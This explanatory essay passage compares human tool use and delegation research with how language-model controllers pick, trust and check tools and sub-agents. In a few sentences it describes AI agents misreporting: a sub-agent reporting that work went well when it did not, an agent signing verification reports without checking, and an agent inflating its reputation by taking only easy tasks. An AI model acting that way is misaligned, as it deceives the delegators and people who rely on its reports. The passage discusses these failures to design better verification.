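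A controller could also predict roughly what a working tool should return and treat a large difference as a warning. That might not be enough, since some of the models that Yang and colleagues tested mentioned such a conflict and still gave the tool's wrong answer. In Wolpert and Kawato's theory, a prediction error automatically reduces a pair's influence, but nothing guarantees that a conflict a language model mentions in its reasoning will affect its answer.

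The theory had some experimental support in 1998, but its specific predictions were untested. People can take hours to adapt to goggles that shift their view or to a machine that pushes their arm, yet they often return to normal very quickly afterwards. They also adapt faster each time the same disturbance comes back. Both findings suggest that the brain stores the new skill separately from the old one and switches between them. *Multiple Paired Forward-Inverse Models for Human Motor Learning and Control* (Haruno, Wolpert and Kawato, 1998) showed in simulations that the scheme can learn to handle several objects, but this doesn't prove that brains work the same way.

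The comparison with tool calls has two limits. A person sees within a fraction of a second how far the can has risen, while a controller often gets no feedback on whether a tool's answer was right. The brain can also average two lifting commands into a sensible intermediate one, but a controller can't average two answers that name different people as German chancellor.

### How to use it

A person who has picked up a tool still has to work out what to do with it, much as a controller has to decide what to pass to a tool. *Rapid trial-and-error learning with simulation supports flexible tool use and physical reasoning* (Allen, Smith and Tenenbaum, 2019) studied this with a computer game. Each level shows a two-dimensional scene with a red object, a green goal area and three unfamiliar tools. The player places one tool anywhere allowed in the scene, and gravity and collisions determine what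 happens next. If the red object doesn't reach the goal, the player can reset the scene and try again.

The researchers had 94 people play 14 levels each. On average, players solved 81% of the levels and made 4.5 attempts per level. Success rates ranged from 31% to 100% by level.

Allen and colleagues explain this speed with a model that has three parts:

1. **Sample.** The model considers only actions likely to have an effect, such as placing a tool above or below an object that can move.
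2. **Simulate.** It imagines each action four times with slightly random collisions, and scores how much closer the red object gets to the goal. If the object would stop 100 pixels away without a tool and gets within 20 pixels with it, the score is 1 − 20/100, or 0.8. The model tries an action in the game if its average score is high enough, or takes the best one so far after considering five.
3. **Update.** It learns from both imagined and real attempts, and shifts its next proposals towards placements that worked well.

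The model needed 4.2 attempts per level on average, close to the players' 4.5, and mostly the same levels were hard for both. Without any adjustment, it also predicted the results of 50 new people on ten new levels, with a correlation of 0.95 between its success rates and theirs. In the first experiment, removing any of the three parts made the fit clearly worse. On the new levels, removing the updating step made no statistically reliable difference, so the evidence for that part is weaker.

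These results don't fit ToolMem's account of people slowly building up knowledge of each tool. The players had never seen the tools before, and Allen and colleagues found no sign that players learned about the game's physics while playing. They did well because they already knew how objects fall, roll and collide, and that knowledge applies to any solid object.

Nothing as general is available for neural tools. Knowing that Midjourney garbles short text is little help in predicting whether another image generator will. The nearest equivalent may be Zhou and colleagues' ratings of what a question demands, which helped predict success even on unfamiliar benchmarks. But using those ratings still requires a record of how each model did on many questions, while a person can judge a new stick by looking at it. ToolMem needs its notes because its tools, unlike the ones in this game, can't be judged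 by looking at them.

The analogy works better for deterministic tools. A controller that understands a calendar program can predict what a call will do, much as a player imagines where a ball will roll. Models that preferred an email tool with a field called `to` over one with `recipient_id` were making this kind of inference from general knowledge.

Allen and colleagues also trained a neural network on 4,500 randomly generated levels, without giving it a way to simulate the physics. It solved the test levels barely more often than chance. This shows that a lot of practice on similar problems isn't always enough, but it is weak evidence about current AI models, because the network was a simple one based on a 2015 design.

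Prior knowledge sometimes slowed the players down. In one level, the easiest way to tip a ball out of a container was to place a tool underneath the container. Many players tried to knock the container over from above instead, and took longer than the model. The players could reset the scene after every mistake, but someone who sends the wrong email can't undo it.

### Whether to accept the result

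The closest human parallel to judging a neural tool is working with an AI assistant that makes mistakes. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) had online workers play a game in which an assistant called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. The workers could accept Marvin's judgment or press a button that gave the right answer. They gained 4 cents for accepting a correct judgment and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one, and pressing the button earned nothing, so accepting was worthwhile only if Marvin had more than an 80% chance of being right.

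The workers couldn't judge the objects themselves, so they had to learn Marvin's *error boundary*, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. For one worker, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. That worker first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and worked out the full rule after about 45 objects.

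Three things made the boundary harder to learn:

- **A more complicated rule.** Workers earned less when Marvin failed on two separate combinations of features (such as red squares and small circles) than when it failed on one.
- **More features.** Workers generally earned less when the objects differed in more ways, because there were more possible rules to consider.
- **Errors on both sides.** When Marvin made mistakes only on certain objects, even if not every time, workers improved steadily and nearly all of them ended up choosing correctly. When Marvin was wrong on 85% of those objects and also on 15% of the others, only about half of the choices were right, and this hardly improved with practice.

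The last result is the most relevant to neural tools, whose mistakes are rarely limited to one easily described kind of input. If Marvin is wrong only about small circles, a single mistake on a small circle is strong evidence of which inputs it gets wrong, but if it makes mistakes on all kinds of input, any one of them could be random.

But part of the difference may come from the payoffs. When Marvin made errors on both groups of objects, accepting its judgment on the more reliable group earned an average of only 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), compared with 4 cents when it never failed on that group. Workers therefore had little to gain from learning the rule. Each condition also had only 25 workers, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying. This probably removed some slow learners too, so the averages may be too high.

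*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) found in three experiments that people could do better with an AI system when they had written descriptions of how it performed on particular kinds of input. The benefit depended on how obvious the system's failures already were and on whether people could correct a wrong output once they knew about it. Controllers seem to need similar descriptions, but in Yang and colleagues' tests, models made little use of simple reliability labels.

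Marvin's partners had no answer of their own, whereas many of the models that accepted wrong search results had answered the same questions correctly from memory. The assembly-line game can therefore help explain why a controller doesn't know where a tool fails, but not why it gives up a correct answer.

Whether models accept an error also depends on where it comes from, and this is hard to explain as a judgment about reliability. The models Yang and colleagues tested adopted wrong arithmetic results much more often from a code executor than from the user or from background text in the prompt (3.8% of the time for background text). Nearly all 14 models in the main test made extra calls when the code executor was wrong, which suggests that they often detected a problem. A worker who kept checking Marvin's judgment and then accepted it anyway would lose 16 cents each time. A controller in everyday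 use usually gets no such penalty, and may never get feedback showing that it was wrong.

### Feedback, trials and memory

People in these experiments learned from much less experience than most AI systems do.

| Learner | What it learned | Feedback | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with reminders | How good their own memory was | Score after each trial | 5 trials |
| People solving puzzles | A placement that works | What the objects did | 4.5 attempts per level |
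| One of Marvin's partners | Which objects Marvin gets wrong | Money gained or lost | About 45 objects |
| ToolMem | One tool's strengths and weaknesses | A score from a person or a language model | About 200 outputs |
| Routers on Nine-by-30k | Which of nine models to choose | Every model's recorded result | 23,027 queries |

The tasks are too different for the numbers to show that people are hundreds of times better at learning about tools. A player needs only one placement that works, and can see when it does. ToolMem has to estimate how well a tool will do on new tasks from scores that are partly due to chance.

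People, too, can need hundreds of trials of each tool to tell two fairly good ones apart. Someone who has used two image generators ten times each will probably have a favourite, but not enough evidence to justify it. So the claim that people gradually learn which tool is best is most doubtful when both tools are fairly good and their mistakes are unpredictable. Controllers often have to choose between tools like these.

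People and controllers also differ in memory. People retain some of what they learn without trying and forget the details. A controller with fixed parameters keeps nothing from one conversation to the next unless a developer stores it, but a stored record stays exact. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could cope with a more complicated error boundary if they had a scratchpad that recorded the assistant's mistakes. ToolMem is such a scratchpad, but its rules, like those of Marvin's partners, can still be too broad ("all small objects") or too narrow ("small red circles").

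Tool updates cause trouble for both people and AI agents. Bansal and colleagues cite their earlier finding that a more accurate version of an AI assistant can make a human-AI team perform worse if it fails in cases where people had learned to trust it. Xu and colleagues found that AI agents' experience with an old version of a program often made them worse at using the new one. Developers could reduce both problems by testing updates for new errors as well as overall accuracy.

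### Delegation between people

Armitage and Redshaw (2024), in *Can you help me?*, point out that people used each other as "thinking tools" long before they had smartphones, for example by asking someone to remind them of an appointment. For a controller that calls another language model, a colleague may be a better comparison than a hammer or a calculator, because a colleague can misunderstand a request, pass the work to someone else, or report that it went well when it didn't.

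Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind develop this comparison into a proposed framework in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026). They argue that a delegator, besides splitting up a task and handing out the parts, also transfers authority and responsibility, sets limits, and needs grounds for trust. The framework draws on research into human organizations and covers delegation by both people and AI agents.

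#### Capability matching

In the framework, the delegator breaks a task into parts narrow enough to match what the available agents can do. It then advertises each part. Agents bid for the work and show certificates of their skills. The winning agent and the delegator agree on a contract that covers monitoring, access to data and what happens if the work fails.

The most useful rule in this part is *contract-first decomposition*, which means delegating a task only if the result can be checked. If the result would be too subjective to check, or checking it would take too much time or money, the delegator divides the task further. For example, a controller might have no way to verify a sub-agent's summary of a novel. If it instead asks for the passage behind each claim, it can at least check that the passage exists and supports the claim. This approach doesn't work for some tasks, since dividing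 up the design of a logo doesn't make its quality any less subjective.

Tomašev and colleagues also include the delegator's knowledge of its own ability, since it might be better off doing the task itself. They warn that a highly capable delegator may overestimate the agents it delegates to. Something like this may have happened in ToolOrchestra's tests, where GPT-5 relied too heavily on the weaker GPT-5-mini.

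This negotiating and checking takes time and money, so the framework has a "complexity floor". Short, predictable tasks with low stakes fall below it and should skip the whole procedure.

#### Trust and reputation

The framework distinguishes an agent's *reputation*, which is a public record of its past work, from *trust*, which is a delegator's own belief that the agent can do a particular task as intended. How much trust a task requires depends on the stakes. A delegator might not trust an agent to translate a contract even if it has a good reputation for translating menus.

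This resembles the difference between a tool's overall success rate and a capability profile. It also has the same weakness, because an agent can build an excellent record by accepting only easy tasks. Tomašev and colleagues suggest replacing the single score with a set of signed credentials for specific skills. That helps only if the issuer has tested the agent on enough hard tasks. A credential for "legal translation" based on ten documents would be as unreliable as ToolOrchestra's descriptions based on ten tasks.

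People also try to keep a good reputation because they want to be hired again. Tomašev and colleagues expect the same incentive to make AI agents more reliable. For current models, the incentive probably acts mostly on the developers, who can respond by improving the model or advertising it better. Advertising may be cheaper, because tool descriptions strongly influence which tools a controller chooses.

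#### Accountability

Responsibility becomes harder to trace when an agent passes on part of its task. Suppose agent A hires agent B, and B hires agent C. A may have no contract with C and no way to observe C's work. In the framework, B checks that work and sends A a signed report, and A is responsible for making sure that B is good at checking.

Suppose C makes a mistake in 10% of its jobs and B catches 80% of those mistakes. A then receives faulty work 2% of the time. If B signs the reports without looking, A receives faulty work 10% of the time, and the reports look the same. A knows from the signature who should answer for a mistake, but can only find out whether B is checking by inspecting some of C's work or paying someone else to inspect it.

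Tomašev and colleagues describe a related danger using a term from organizational research, the *zone of indifference*, which is the range of instructions a worker carries out without thinking critically about them. If every agent in a chain has a wide zone, a small misunderstanding at the start can pass through the whole chain unquestioned. They therefore propose that agents stop and query ambiguous requests, even ones that break no rule. The same habit would help when a tool returns a doubtful result.

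The framework also proposes using cryptographic proofs to verify, without revealing private data, that an agent did a calculation correctly. Such a proof could confirm that a particular neural network processed a particular input, but not that the network's answer is true, which is usually harder to establish with neural tools.

The comparison with human organizations is weakest on penalties. An employee who makes a serious mistake may lose their job, and a contractor may have to pay damages. A language model has no salary or property to lose, so any real penalty falls on the company that built or operates it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an agent that abandons a job should pay the extra cost of a replacement, but this rule would work only if the agent had an owner with money and a legal duty to pay.

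#### Which comparison fits which tool

Calculators, code executors and database queries fit the tool analogy best. They do exactly what the call specifies, so the controller mainly has to understand them and supply the right inputs. The complexity floor rules out negotiating a contract with a tool as simple as a calculator.

Protein-structure predictors, image generators and models that read X-rays are also better thought of as tools than as colleagues. Tomašev and colleagues count handing a task to a specialist model "without any notable agency" as one kind of delegation, but most of their framework adds little in such cases. AlphaFold can't accept responsibility for a task, ask for clarification or delegate part of the work. It is more like a laboratory instrument whose accuracy varies with the sample, so the controller needs a capability profile and a way to check results.

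The delegation framework fits tools that choose how to do a task. These include the large models that Orchestrator-8B calls, the sub-agents that read documents for a controller, and any agent with tools of its own. A vague request can misdirect them, and the controller may receive only their report of what they did. Whether search fits depends on the service. A search engine that returns web pages is an ordinary tool, but a service that reads the pages and writes its own answer is closer to a research assistant.

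Some parts of the framework also apply to very simple tools. A program that sends payments makes no decisions, but its mistakes can be impossible to reverse. Tomašev and colleagues recommend granting access to high-stakes systems only for the task at hand, with human approval where appropriate. For a payment tool, those limits matter more than whether it is more like a hand tool or a colleague.
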